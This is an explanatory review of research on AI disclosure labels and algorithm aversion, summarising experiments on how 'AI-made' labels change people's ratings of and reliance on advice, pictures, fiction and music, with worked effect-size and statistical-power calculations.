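# AI Disclosure Labels, Algorithm Aversion and the Cost to Useful AI

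## What are AI disclosure labels, and what is algorithm aversion?

An AI disclosure label is a visible or audible notice that AI made, altered or is delivering something. It may be a line under a picture or the opening sentence of a chat. It is meant to let people know what they are dealing with, but it can also change how they judge the content. Readers often rate a story or a piece of advice lower once they learn that AI wrote it, even when every word is the same. The label penalty is this drop in rating, trust or use compared with identical content presented as human-made or with no label.

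Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, measured the effect with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one dull incident on a bus in ninety-nine styles. They took thirty of the retellings in English translation and had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 rewrite the incident in the same thirty styles. Then 556 people read pairs of passages, one from the book and one by GPT-4, and picked the one that better matched the named style. The passages stayed the same throughout, and only the authorship labels changed. People who saw no labels chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time, and those who saw true labels chose it 47.8% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels for another group, so that GPT-4's text carried the human author's name, people chose it 61.5% of the time, 13.7 percentage points more than with true labels.

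Some of that movement may reflect respect for a famous name, since the human label read "by Queneau" and credited the translator. Haverals and Martin tested neutral wording only with AI models as judges. Porter and Machery's poetry experiment, reanalysed in *Beauty Is Human* (2026), has the same weakness because its human label also named a known poet. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu et al., 2025) provides better evidence because it used the plain labels "Human Generated" and "AI Generated". Raters could not tell the two kinds of text apart without labels, yet they favoured text labelled as human by a preference score of over 30%, even when the labels were false.

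The penalty does not appear in every study. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco (2026) gave 254 people a story of about 200 words that was labeled as human-written, labeled as AI-written, or had no author line, and found no systematic change in their average evaluations.

### Four kinds of disclosure

The most familiar kind of AI disclosure label is a visible one on content, such as the "Made with AI" label on the social network X. In May 2026, a pseudonymous artist attached that label to a crop of a real Monet, a *Water Lilies* canvas from about 1915, and asked people to explain why the image was inferior to a genuine Monet. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *6.7 million people thought they were ripping apart an AI-generated Monet painting* that many people found fault with the composition and the greens. A painter defended the picture and an art historian recognised it. The episode is weak evidence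 of the label's effect, because nobody saw the same post without the label and the artist had asked for faults. It does show that a label is a claim about origin that can be false.

Visible labels may also affect how people judge unlabelled items. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, review work in which warnings on some posts made posts without warnings seem more credible. The equivalent for AI labels is implied authenticity, the extra credibility that unlabelled content gains when other content is labelled.

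A chatbot's notice that it is a chatbot differs from a label on a finished item because it concerns who is speaking. Users usually see it before they read anything else, so it can affect what they are willing to type as well as how they judge the replies.

Creators, such as designers or colleagues, can also tell others that they used AI, and people may then judge them for it. The University of Michigan's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 Americans read AI-written messages, such as an emailed apology. Those who knew that AI had written the text called the sender "lazy" and "insincere", while those who believed a person had written it chose words like "genuine". The researchers supplied this information, so the experiment did not test how people judge senders who admit to using AI. Those senders may be judged more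 or less harshly, while those who keep quiet risk exposure, which is when others discover AI use that was not disclosed.

The remaining kind is the machine-readable mark, such as a watermark or metadata, which software can detect but people usually cannot. A mark that nobody notices can lower people's ratings only if a platform detects it and adds a visible label. This is one reason to consider machine-readable marks and visible labels separately when assessing what labelling laws require.

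### Algorithm aversion and its opposite

The suspicion that people judge machines more harshly than humans is much older than generative AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty forecasting studies and concluded that simple statistical formulas beat human judges. A later analysis of 136 studies found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Professionals mostly kept relying on their own judgment. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named this reluctance and identified one cause.

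In their first study, 361 people acted as business-school admissions officers. They saw eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how well that student had done compared with classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model to make the same forecasts from the same facts. Before the main task, some participants watched the model forecast fifteen students' performance and saw the true results. Others made fifteen forecasts themselves and saw the true results, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide a bonus of up to $10, based on ten new students.

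People who had watched the model at work were less likely to bet on it, even though its forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average and the participants' own earned $1.38. Four of the five studies varied what people had seen beforehand, and the result held in each. In one of these, people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Two others used a different task, ranking American states by airline passengers, in which people made 90 to 97% more error than the model. Of the 741 participants across all five studies who saw both forecasters perform, 83% saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. Among only those who saw the model do better, the drop was still clear in three of the four studies, but in the smaller airline study it could have been chance.

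Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to how people learn from mistakes. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among people who had watched it forecast. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, did not reliably reduce people's confidence in themselves.

The 2015 paper found that seeing a forecasting formula err put people off it. The term "algorithm aversion" has since widened to mean any tendency to reject an algorithm's output when the same output from a person would be accepted, and people often cite the 2015 paper for that broader claim. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) object to this in *Algorithm appreciation*, pointing out that participants in the 2015 studies who had not yet seen any forecasts either preferred the formula or had no preference.

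In their own experiments, Logg and colleagues found the opposite of algorithm aversion, which they called algorithm appreciation. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Some participants read that it came from other people and the rest that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because Logg and colleagues had produced the number by averaging 415 earlier guesses. People moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The same happened with forecasts of pop-chart positions and of who would find whom attractive. 119 researchers from their own profession who tried to predict the attraction result expected aversion.

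A further experiment by Logg and colleagues helps show how far the two papers conflict. It reused the airline task without showing anyone a track record. When participants could bet on either the model or another participant's estimate, 88% chose the model. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66% did. So part of what looks like distrust of machines may be a preference for one's own opinion, and the rest appears only after people see the machine make a mistake. A sample of 70 national-security professionals gave little weight to advice from either a person or an algorithm, and their forecasts with algorithmic advice were less accurate than those of lay people. *In Praise of Computation*, a later study that offered a simple choice between a person and an algorithm in diverse settings, found people about equally divided.

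All of these tasks had a right answer, or at least a number that participants could move towards. A poem doesn't, so there is no lost bonus to show that a reader who marks it down has made an error.

### Weight on advice and Cohen's d

Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved with a ratio called weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

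Suppose someone first guesses 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 120. They moved 20 of a possible 40, so the weight on advice is 20/40 = 0.5. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 that they adopted it fully. The ratio is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, and Logg and colleagues set results above 1 to 1 and results below 0 to 0. The ratio measures uptake, meaning what people do with the content, whereas a rating records only their opinion. Someone who hears from one randomly chosen person should generally average the two guesses, which gives a weight of 0.5, but in earlier research people gave advice a weight of only 0.30 to 0.35.

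In the photograph experiment, the average weight was 0.45 for the "algorithm" and 0.30 for "other people". How large this 0.15 gap is depends on how much individuals differ from one another. Cohen's d accounts for this by dividing the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The standard deviation here was about 0.36, so d = 0.15/0.36 ≈ 0.42 in the algorithm's favour.

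A value of d is hard to picture, so it helps to turn it into a probability. Take an experiment with a label penalty of d = 0.21, and draw one rating at random from the people who saw no label and one from those who saw an AI label. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, the gap between two such draws averages 0.21 standard deviations and has a spread of its own of √2, or about 1.41. The chance that the unlabelled rating is the higher one is therefore

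Φ(0.21/√2) = Φ(0.148) ≈ 0.56

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point. So the unlabelled rating wins about 56% of the time, against 50% if the label did nothing. The figure is approximate for real questionnaires, where a five-point scale produces many ties. By the same sum, the 0.42 above comes to about 62%.

### Separating the label from the content

An AI-written text can score badly because it is bad, or because readers know where it came from. To pull the two apart, researchers cross them: they collect both human-made and AI-made items and assign the stated source at random, so that some labels are true and some are false. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, did this with advice to a friend facing a break-up, fifty pieces by people and fifty by GPT-4. Each of 641 participants rated five texts,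 all under the same stated source. The average scores for overall quality, out of 5, were:

| Who wrote it | Told a person wrote it | Told nothing | Told AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

The difference between the two rows shows the effect of the content. GPT-4's advice scored higher under every label (d = 0.41). The differences within each row show the effect of the label. The AI label had the lowest score in both rows, but the differences were too small to meet the researchers' threshold for significance. In a second experiment with 500 people, they repeated the stated source on every page. This time the AI label clearly lowered scores (d = 0.26), though the effect of the content was still about twice as large.

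Festor and colleagues dropped 288 of the original 931 participants in the first experiment because they could not recall what they had been told about authorship. This limits the comparison to people who remembered the label, but it is also a weakness because the people left in each group may no longer be alike. The number who could not recall the label also suggests that many people will not notice real ones.

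If every text in the table were honestly labelled, GPT-4's advice would still score higher than the human writers' advice, 3.91 against 3.64, but the gap would be smaller than for the unlabelled texts, which scored 4.08 and 3.60. An experiment that uses only AI-made items, like the Michigan one, can measure how much a label lowers ratings of AI work, which is what people writing a labelling rule most need to know. It can't show whether labelled AI work is still better than the human alternative, or how a "human-made" label affects ratings of work that people really made.

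In experiments that use only human-made items, every AI label is false. They measure the penalty for labeling work as AI-made when it isn't, and the result applies to real AI work only if readers respond to it in the same way. These experiments also don't measure how good AI work is, and neither does any other study that varies only the stated author. Raj, who ran such a study on creative writing, told PsyPost that it "does not speak to the quality of AI-generated creative goods at all" (*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*).

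Some evidence suggests that people notice when a label is false. Mitrevska and colleagues showed 30 people real and AI-generated faces labeled "Made with AI", labeled "Made by a human" or left unlabeled, and recorded their brain activity. Wrongly labeled faces produced a larger P3, a brain response linked to re-evaluating what one has seen, than unlabeled faces. The sample was small, and the team had picked AI faces that an earlier group of viewers agreed looked artificial, so false labels may have been easier to spot than they usually are.

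## Do people take advice less seriously when told it comes from AI?

People often rate advice lower when told it comes from AI, but most experiments that measured behavior found that they were no less likely to follow it. Some found that people relied more on AI than on human advisers. Most experiments have measured opinions, which are easy to collect.

### The same medical advice under three labels

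*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) offers the best experimental model for this question. Every participant read the same four short exchanges, written to resemble those on a health platform. In each, a layperson asked about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux and got one reply. The researchers told a third of the participants that a human physician had written the replies, a third that an AI had, and a third that a physician and an AI had produced them together.

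In the first study, 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities rated the replies on seven-point scales. They rated the "physician" replies as more empathic than the "AI" replies (d = 0.27) and more reliable (d = 0.28). With a gap of 0.28, a randomly chosen rating of a "physician" reply would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an "AI" reply about 58% of the time, so the effect is real but hard to see in any single reader. Ratings of how easy the replies were to understand did not differ. This is evidence against a general dislike of AI, which would probably have lowered every score.

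Adding a doctor to the AI label did not improve ratings. Replies labeled "physician and AI" were rated lower than those labeled "physician" by almost exactly as much as those labeled "AI" were (d = 0.26 for empathy and 0.29 for reliability). "Physician and AI" was the only true label of the three, because ChatGPT had drafted the replies and a physician had edited and checked them. In *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision*, a randomized trial of AI skin cancer apps, adding a dermatologist to the AI's advice did raise trust and, through trust, people's intention to follow the advice, particularly when the assessment was high-risk or the user was worried. The results may differ because people reading general advice about acid reflux have less reason to care whether a doctor checked it.

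The second study used 1,230 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Reis and colleagues found the gaps in empathy and reliability again (d of at least 0.21), and this time they also asked how willing people would be to follow the advice. Any mention of AI lowered that willingness by at least 0.31 standard deviations. This is the largest effect in the paper and the one that matters most for patients, but participants were only imagining themselves as the patient when they rated their willingness on a five-point scale.

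At the end, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the replies, not knowing that it didn't exist. The share who saved the link was 19.3% in the physician group, 18.5% in the AI group and 22.9% in the combined group. Neither of the last two differed reliably from the physician group, even though the labels had changed people's opinions of the replies. People who had rated the replies higher were more likely to save the link, so saving it partly reflected their opinions. But saving a link is very different from taking a doctor's advice, and Reis and colleagues read the result only as a sign that people are curious about such tools.

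### Doubt about AI or deference to experts

Neither study included a group that saw the replies without a label, so the 0.28 gap could mean that people rated replies lower when they were labelled as AI, or higher when they were labelled as a physician's. Which one it is matters for a labelling rule, because the rule would put a notice on AI advice but would not put "licensed physician" on everything else.

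There is some evidence that expert titles explain a good part of the gap between advice labelled as AI and advice labelled as expert. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets and found that people moved 37% of the way towards the advice when the adviser was described neutrally, 48% when the adviser sounded highly competent and 32% when the adviser sounded poor. In a follow-up experiment with 1,029 people, reported in *ChatGPT, is the influenza vaccination useful?*, Beckmann, Link and Bachl found that arguments for vaccination did better with an expert label than with an AI label or no source.

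Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, varied the label on financial advice separately from its style. They wrote three versions of the advice for each of eight money problems, with the same facts, figures, recommendation and core reasoning. One version had the neutral, analytical tone they associated with AI, one the structured tone of a certified financial planner, and one the chatty tone of an online forum. Some of the 285 American participants saw true labels, some saw false ones and some saw none.

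The planner's style scored higher than the AI style on nine of ten ratings (d between 0.20 and 0.47), including how much people said they would rely on the advice. Among people who saw no labels, it still scored higher on eight of ten, by as much as 0.60, so readers who mark AI advice down may be reacting to how it sounds. True labels shifted only one rating, how well the advice fitted the person's situation, and did not reliably change the gap between the styles. A false label could have a larger effect. When AI-style advice was labelled as an expert's instead of left unlabelled, its scores for fit and overall quality each rose by 0.47, while relabelling hardly changed the scores of the planner's version. That looks like deference to experts, but the comparison is only descriptive. The researchers also constructed the "AI style" themselves, and real chatbots may not share it.

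Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, test this more directly, on a subject where one might expect people to insist on a human. They took twenty dilemmas from The Ethicist, Kwame Anthony Appiah's New York Times column, and had GPT-4 answer them after seeing one sample of his writing. In a pilot, participants who didn't know who had written each answer picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. A panel of clergy and academics did so 55.5% of the time, a margin that could be chance in so small a group.

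The main experiment put 642 people into three groups, each person seeing five dilemmas:

| What people saw | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only, before any advice | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with true labels | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without labels | 53.7% |

The labels reduced the share of people choosing GPT-4's answer by about seven percentage points, though the text was identical. That effect is much smaller than the reluctance people showed before they had read anything. Some of the increase from 27% to 47% may come from a change of wording, since the first group said whom they would rather hear from and the other two said which answer was more useful. The labels also identified the human expert, so part of the seven-point drop may again be credit to the expert.

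People judge AI advisers in general more harshly than they judge particular pieces of AI advice. *Me vs. the machine?* asked people which they would prefer on a scale from 0 (AI) to 100 (a human), with 50 as no preference. The average across ten topics was 62.9 (d = 0.74). People leaned towards AI only for technology and software, and they preferred humans most strongly for dating and relationships, where advice overlaps with emotional support. A general preference in a survey, even one this large, is weak evidence of how people respond to advice they are actually reading.

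### Clinicians who could not tell

Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, gave 43 licensed Swedish psychologists and psychotherapists readers' letters from a newspaper advice column, each with two replies. A professional had written one reply for the newspaper, and a chatbot built on GPT-4 had written the other. The researchers had removed obvious giveaways such as bullet points from the chatbot's replies. The clinicians rated both replies without knowing their source and then guessed it.

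They guessed right 45% of the time, no better than chance. Without knowing who wrote each reply, they rated the AI's higher for emotional empathy (3.45 against 3.05 out of 5) and for motivational empathy, the drive to respond helpfully. They rated scientific quality about the same. But they preferred the reply they believed an expert had written in 93.55% of cases. Replies they took for an expert's averaged 4.12 for emotional empathy, compared with 2.42 for those they took for AI.

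The clinicians guessed the source of each reply themselves, so disliking a reply may have led them to believe an AI wrote it, rather than the belief lowering their rating. The size of the gap makes this likely. It is roughly 1.9 standard deviations, whereas the labels that Reis and colleagues assigned at random moved ratings by 0.2 to 0.3. The clinicians' 45% accuracy also fits, since anyone who credits the expert with the better reply will be wrong slightly more than half the time if the AI's replies are a little better. The study does show that clinicians couldn't tell the sources apart, and that many of them expect good advice to come from a person. It fell short of its planned 64 participants for lack of time and money, so it could have missed smaller effects of the true source.

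### When the label helps, and when nobody reads it

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, found nearly the opposite of a penalty. Their 69 readers, nearly all of whom knew language models well, judged abstracts of machine-learning papers. Each abstract had a human original, a version edited by Llama 3.1 8B, and a version the same model wrote from the full paper. Half the readers knew which kind they were reading and half had to guess. Those who guessed identified 35 of 98 correctly, about the rate expected by chance with three options.

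Average trust, on a scale from −2 to 2, was as follows:

| Abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Edited by the model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by the model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure itself builds trust, even for abstracts written entirely by the model. Their results support this well for the human and edited versions but hardly at all for the fully generated one, whose score barely changed. The readers who had to guess the source are also an odd baseline, because looking for signs of AI may have made them suspicious of everything they read, and a label can seem reassuring compared with not knowing. Still, when readers who knew the sources chose among all three versions, 55% chose the edited one, while those who had to guess showed no clear preference. Disclosing AI help did no harm with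 these readers, all of whom had used language models.

Far more often, a label may do nothing because people don't take it in. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 German adults a short text by ChatGPT on diets, supplements or snacks. A nutrition scientist had checked all three texts. For half the readers, a line directly below the text stated that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. The other half were given no source.

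The label had almost no effect on trust, interest, perceived understanding, intention to act or willingness to share. Differences ranged from d = −0.03 to 0.14, and none was statistically significant. Trust came closest to significance, at 5.21 with the label and 5.38 without it on a seven-point scale. Intention to act on the advice was 4.38 with the label and 4.47 without it.

Only 41.5% of the people shown the label said afterwards that the text named a source, and only 135 of 383 (35%) could say that the source was an AI. The null result therefore can't rule out a penalty among attentive readers. If the label lowered trust by 0.28 standard deviations, as in the medical experiment, but only for the 35% who registered it, the average effect over the whole group would be about 0.10. König and colleagues had enough participants to detect an effect of 0.2 reliably, but not 0.1. Their experiment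 does show that a small line of text under an article has little effect across a population.

The researchers looked at those readers separately and found one difference. People who had noticed the label were less willing to share the text than people who had missed it (3.34 against 3.83). But the people who noticed it also had more education and knew more about nutrition, and they may have been choosier to begin with. Only 17 of the 569 people who wrote a friend a message summarizing the text mentioned AI.

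### What people do with the advice

Newer experiments measure how much weight people put on advice, or what they chose or gave after hearing it. In Fu and Hanaki (2024), *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, students in Osaka estimated how much of a news article a human had written, saw an estimate from ChatGPT, fellow students or linguists, and then revised their own. They gave ChatGPT more weight than their peers. They also gave linguists more weight than their peers, but less than ChatGPT in the main experiment and more than ChatGPT in a later one. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated the fitted weight on a forecast at 0.65 for an enterprise AI system and 0.55 for both a personal AI assistant and a human expert. The uncertainty around the AI figures is wide (0.42 to 0.79 for the enterprise system), so the cautious interpretation is that people used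 all three about equally. Calculating the weight on advice directly gave 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the expert.

AI advice seems to have a larger advantage in conversation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered tricky questions about physics, logic and probability, discussed some of them with an adviser and answered again. Language models persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two index funds, one plainly worse than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade had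 a significantly weaker effect.

These results do not isolate the effect of the label, because the AI and the humans each gave their own advice and the AI may have argued better. They do show that people who know they are dealing with an AI can follow its advice as readily as a person's.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, measured ratings and behaviour in the same experiment. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody, and the researchers truthfully told them whether their adviser was an AI or a human. People rated the AI far above the human advisers, by d = 0.92 for trustworthiness and 0.89 for the quality of the advice. The AI also wrote about eight times as many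 words as the human advisers and affirmed participants' plans in 87% of chats, against 47% for humans.

People donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but these differences could easily be due to chance. When the advisers suggested a sum, the AI's average (£36.70) was almost the same as the humans' (£35.90), which may be why the better-liked adviser had no more influence. Only 64% of those talking to a human believed it, which weakens the comparison, though the donation result held when Maier and colleagues looked only at people who believed it.

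So people's ratings of AI advice do not closely match how much they follow it. Reis and colleagues found lower ratings for AI but no fall in clicks, and Maier and colleagues found much higher ratings for AI but no rise in its influence. Physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* gave more doses of a drug to patients whom an AI had wrongly classed as sensitive to it, regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was.

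One body of evidence conflicts with this. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to accept a recommendation, but showed no preference when they only evaluated the content. The preference weakened when the decision felt remote or of little personal relevance. Judging by the ethical dilemmas, part of the explanation may be that people can prefer a human adviser and still be influenced by an AI's advice. The group asked in advance chose ChatGPT for only about a quarter of the dilemmas, while a separate group that could read both answers, truthfully labelled, split almost evenly.

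### When a label leaves advice-taking intact

People are therefore less likely to discount AI advice when they can inspect it. They also seem less likely to discount it on subjects they think suit a machine, such as technology. This fits the broader account that people accept AI where they think it is more capable than humans and see little need for personal treatment. An adviser labelled as AI loses ground when compared with a doctor or a famous columnist, but may not when compared with an anonymous text or a fellow student.

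In the first experiment of *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, people took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a human but accepted it just as often. In the model that best fitted their responses, people needed more evidence before accepting or rejecting the algorithm's advice. Clinicians may benefit from this extra thought.

*Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions* compared aftercare videos presented by a real person with videos presented by AI-generated presenters. People were as willing to follow instructions from a lifelike avatar as from the real person (6.53 against 6.52), and disclosing the use of AI had no significant overall effect on their willingness to do so. But people who knew that AI had made the video were less willing to return to the same dentist than those who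 had watched a real person (d of about 0.35).

If people still follow advice after learning it comes from AI, that is only welcome when the advice is good. The fund chatbot was just as persuasive when people believed a bank had provided it and knew the bank had an interest in the sale. Jones and colleagues also varied whether their AI assistant was always right or always wrong. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

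## Does an AI label lower the value people see in art and writing?

People tend to rate the same picture, poem or story a little lower when they believe an AI made it. The drop is larger for judgments of skill, meaning or price than for how much they like the work. Two experiments with small sums of real money at stake found no clear drop in what readers would give up to read more.

### Pictures

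The broadest evidence on visual art comes from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, gathered experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024 in which researchers told people that AI had made a picture. The comparison was with reactions to art that had a human label or no label. De Rooij sorted the results by the kind of reaction:

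| Reaction | Examples | Studies | Measured effects | Pooled effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory | How colours and shapes look | 6 | 16 | Small, negative |
| Emotional | Liking, beauty, awe | 27 | 94 | Small, negative |
| Meaning | Intent, skill, creativity | 26 | 49 | Moderate, negative |

By convention, a Cohen's d of about 0.2 is a small effect and about 0.5 is a moderate one. So the label slightly changes how good people think a picture looks and how much they enjoy it, and it does more to lower their opinion of the thought and skill behind it.

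The results behind these averages varied widely between experiments. Older participants marked AI art down more than younger ones, and the penalty was larger in online experiments than in laboratories or galleries. Pictures of recognisable things had a smaller penalty on meaning than abstract art did, but a larger one on emotion. These factors left large differences unexplained, which is why de Rooij doubts that the bias is a fixed feature of how people respond to art.

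Some of the penalty for AI labels may come from how researchers described the AI. Many experiments presented it as an artist working alone, but artists mostly use it as a tool. De Rooij said in *Bias against AI art is so deep* (Dolan, 2026) that this framing may provoke a stronger reaction that has "no clear real-world counterpart".

It also matters whether people see both labels side by side. Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, showed 119 people 28 pictures, with half randomly labeled as AI-made and half as human-made. The AI label lowered the average rating on all eight questions. On a seven-point scale, the drop was 0.45 points for how expensive the picture seemed and 0.30 for skill, but only 0.12 for liking and 0.08 for brightness. More than 70% said they could not have told the two kinds apart without the labels.

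Ratings fell by 0.18 points overall, which Horton and colleagues report as d = 0.51. The d is this large because each person rated both kinds of picture, so the calculation divides the drop by how much the gap between the two varied from person to person, which is much less than the ratings themselves varied. It is therefore not comparable with the 0.28 that Reis and colleagues found for medical advice.

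Horton and colleagues then showed the same pictures to 415 other people. Some saw AI labels on every picture, some saw no labels, and some saw only a warning that AI had made some of the pictures. The AI label still lowered ratings of price and skill, but it no longer reliably affected ratings of qualities such as colour and complexity. The warning alone also lowered ratings of skill compared with no labels, so a general notice that a gallery contains some AI work may affect how visitors judge everything in it.

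### Poems and stories

The largest body of evidence on creative writing is Raj, Berg and Seamans's *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, which reports sixteen experiments with 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024. ChatGPT wrote the text in fifteen of them. The researchers told some readers this and told others that a person had written it, usually "a participant in a prior study". That wording avoids the famous-name problem in the Queneau and poetry experiments.

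The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. A story that would otherwise score 5 out of 7 would score about 4.7. Raj and colleagues tried many ways to shrink the penalty, and none worked reliably:

| What the researchers varied | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|
| First or third person, poem or prose, emotional tone | No consistent change |
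| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller for aliens in one experiment, but not when they repeated it |
| Judging the text as art or for objective quality | No change |
| Reading beforehand about AI's emotional or reasoning abilities | No change |
| Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture | Larger in one experiment, no change in the next three |
| Saying that a person wrote the text with AI's help | About the same penalty as for AI alone |

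The last experiment tested whether the quality of ChatGPT's writing explained the result. It gave each of 1,572 people one of five winning stories from a *Writer's Digest* competition, all written by people. Saying that an AI had written the story lowered its appeal by 0.393 points, and saying that a person had used an AI to write it lowered it by 0.390. So writers would gain little from a rule that let them declare "AI-assisted" instead of "AI-generated". The distinction may matter more for paintings. In a study by Horton and colleagues, people rated the creativity of a painting by an artist "collaborating" with an AI 0.58 points below that of a painting labelled as human-made and 0.46 points above that of one labelled as AI-made.

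The penalty was clearer in some experiments than in others. In one with 2,755 readers, the label reduced enjoyment but had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity or quality. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), an early version of the project, reported no meaningful effect on short stories and a negative one on poems. Raj withdrew it in June 2024, and the later experiments did find the penalty in stories. Every experiment compared an AI label with a human one, so the 6.2% includes any credit readers gave for a human author. The explanation that best fitted the data was that readers found the labelled work less authentic.

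AI models show the same bias more strongly when they judge writing. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals (2025) had models judge the Queneau retellings and measured a 34.3-point swing towards passages labelled as human-written, about two and a half times the swing among people. A publisher that used a model to screen labelled submissions could therefore increase the penalty for AI-labelled work.

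### Whether 254 readers could have found the penalty

In a preregistered short-fiction experiment, Todasco found no reliable penalty for the AI label. Claude wrote both stories. The human label named "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", and the AI label named Claude. Readers rated creativity, enjoyment, originality and how likely they were to recommend the story, each out of 7. The four ratings together averaged 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no author line.

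The gap between the human and AI labels is 0.20 points, or about 4%. This is in the same direction as the 6.2% that Raj and colleagues found and about two-thirds as large. A 6.2% penalty in Todasco's experiment would have been

0.062 × 4.72 ≈ 0.29 points

There were 77 readers in the human-label group and 83 in the AI-label group, and the standard deviation of their ratings was about 1.42. The standard error, which is the typical amount by which chance moves a gap between two groups of this size, is therefore

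1.42 × √(1/77 + 1/83) ≈ 0.22 points

If the true penalty were 0.29 points, an experiment the size of Todasco's would find a statistically significant gap only about one time in four. He would have needed about 370 readers for each label to have a four-in-five chance. The 95% confidence interval around his result runs from a penalty of about 0.64 points to a bonus of about 0.24, so the result is consistent with the penalty in Raj's experiments and also with no penalty. Todasco acknowledges that the experiment could detect medium effects but not small ones.

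Inattention probably doesn't explain the result, because Todasco excluded people who could not recall the label. The remaining participants' time estimates also suggest that they took in the labels, since they guessed that the story took about 6 minutes to write with the AI label and 148 minutes with the human label. The unlabelled stories scored lowest, although that could be chance, so this experiment gives no evidence that adding an AI label to unlabelled work would lower its ratings.

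The average may also hide opposite reactions. Readers with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend the story when it had a human label, but readers who were enthusiastic about AI showed no such difference.

### Music

In music, the label seems to affect what listeners imagine more than how much they like a piece. Wu and Holmes (2026) found that when people believed an AI had composed a piece of instrumental music, they were less likely to imagine a story while listening, and the stories they did imagine were less engaging. This held even when a person had composed the music. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* reports that the drop was somewhat larger for music that AI had composed, so listeners may also have been responding to the sound, though the difference was not firm.

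Experiments have often found that AI labels have no effect on how much people like a work. In one study in *AI composer bias* (2022), listeners gave lower ratings to music that they guessed was by an AI. In the next study, telling people whether an AI or a human had composed some electronic music had no effect on how much they liked it. Listeners already associated electronic music with AI composers, so the label may have given them little new information. PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias* reports that Suqi Chia and colleagues also found no negative bias when they randomly labelled AI-generated pop songs as human or AI compositions.

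*Listeners say they hate AI music* (University of Dayton, 2026) summarises research by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe in which 88% of people said they preferred human-made music in general. After listening for a minute, they rated a song labelled AI-generated as highly as the same song labelled human-made, but they were 15 to 25% less willing to endorse the AI-labelled version publicly, for example by sharing it.

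### Favourite pictures and who people think made them

Much of the art people see online has no label, so they have to guess whether a human or an AI made it. *Beauty Is Human* examines such guesses with data from a test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in 2024. Readers said whether a human had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and then named their favourite. The median reader identified 60% of the pictures correctly.

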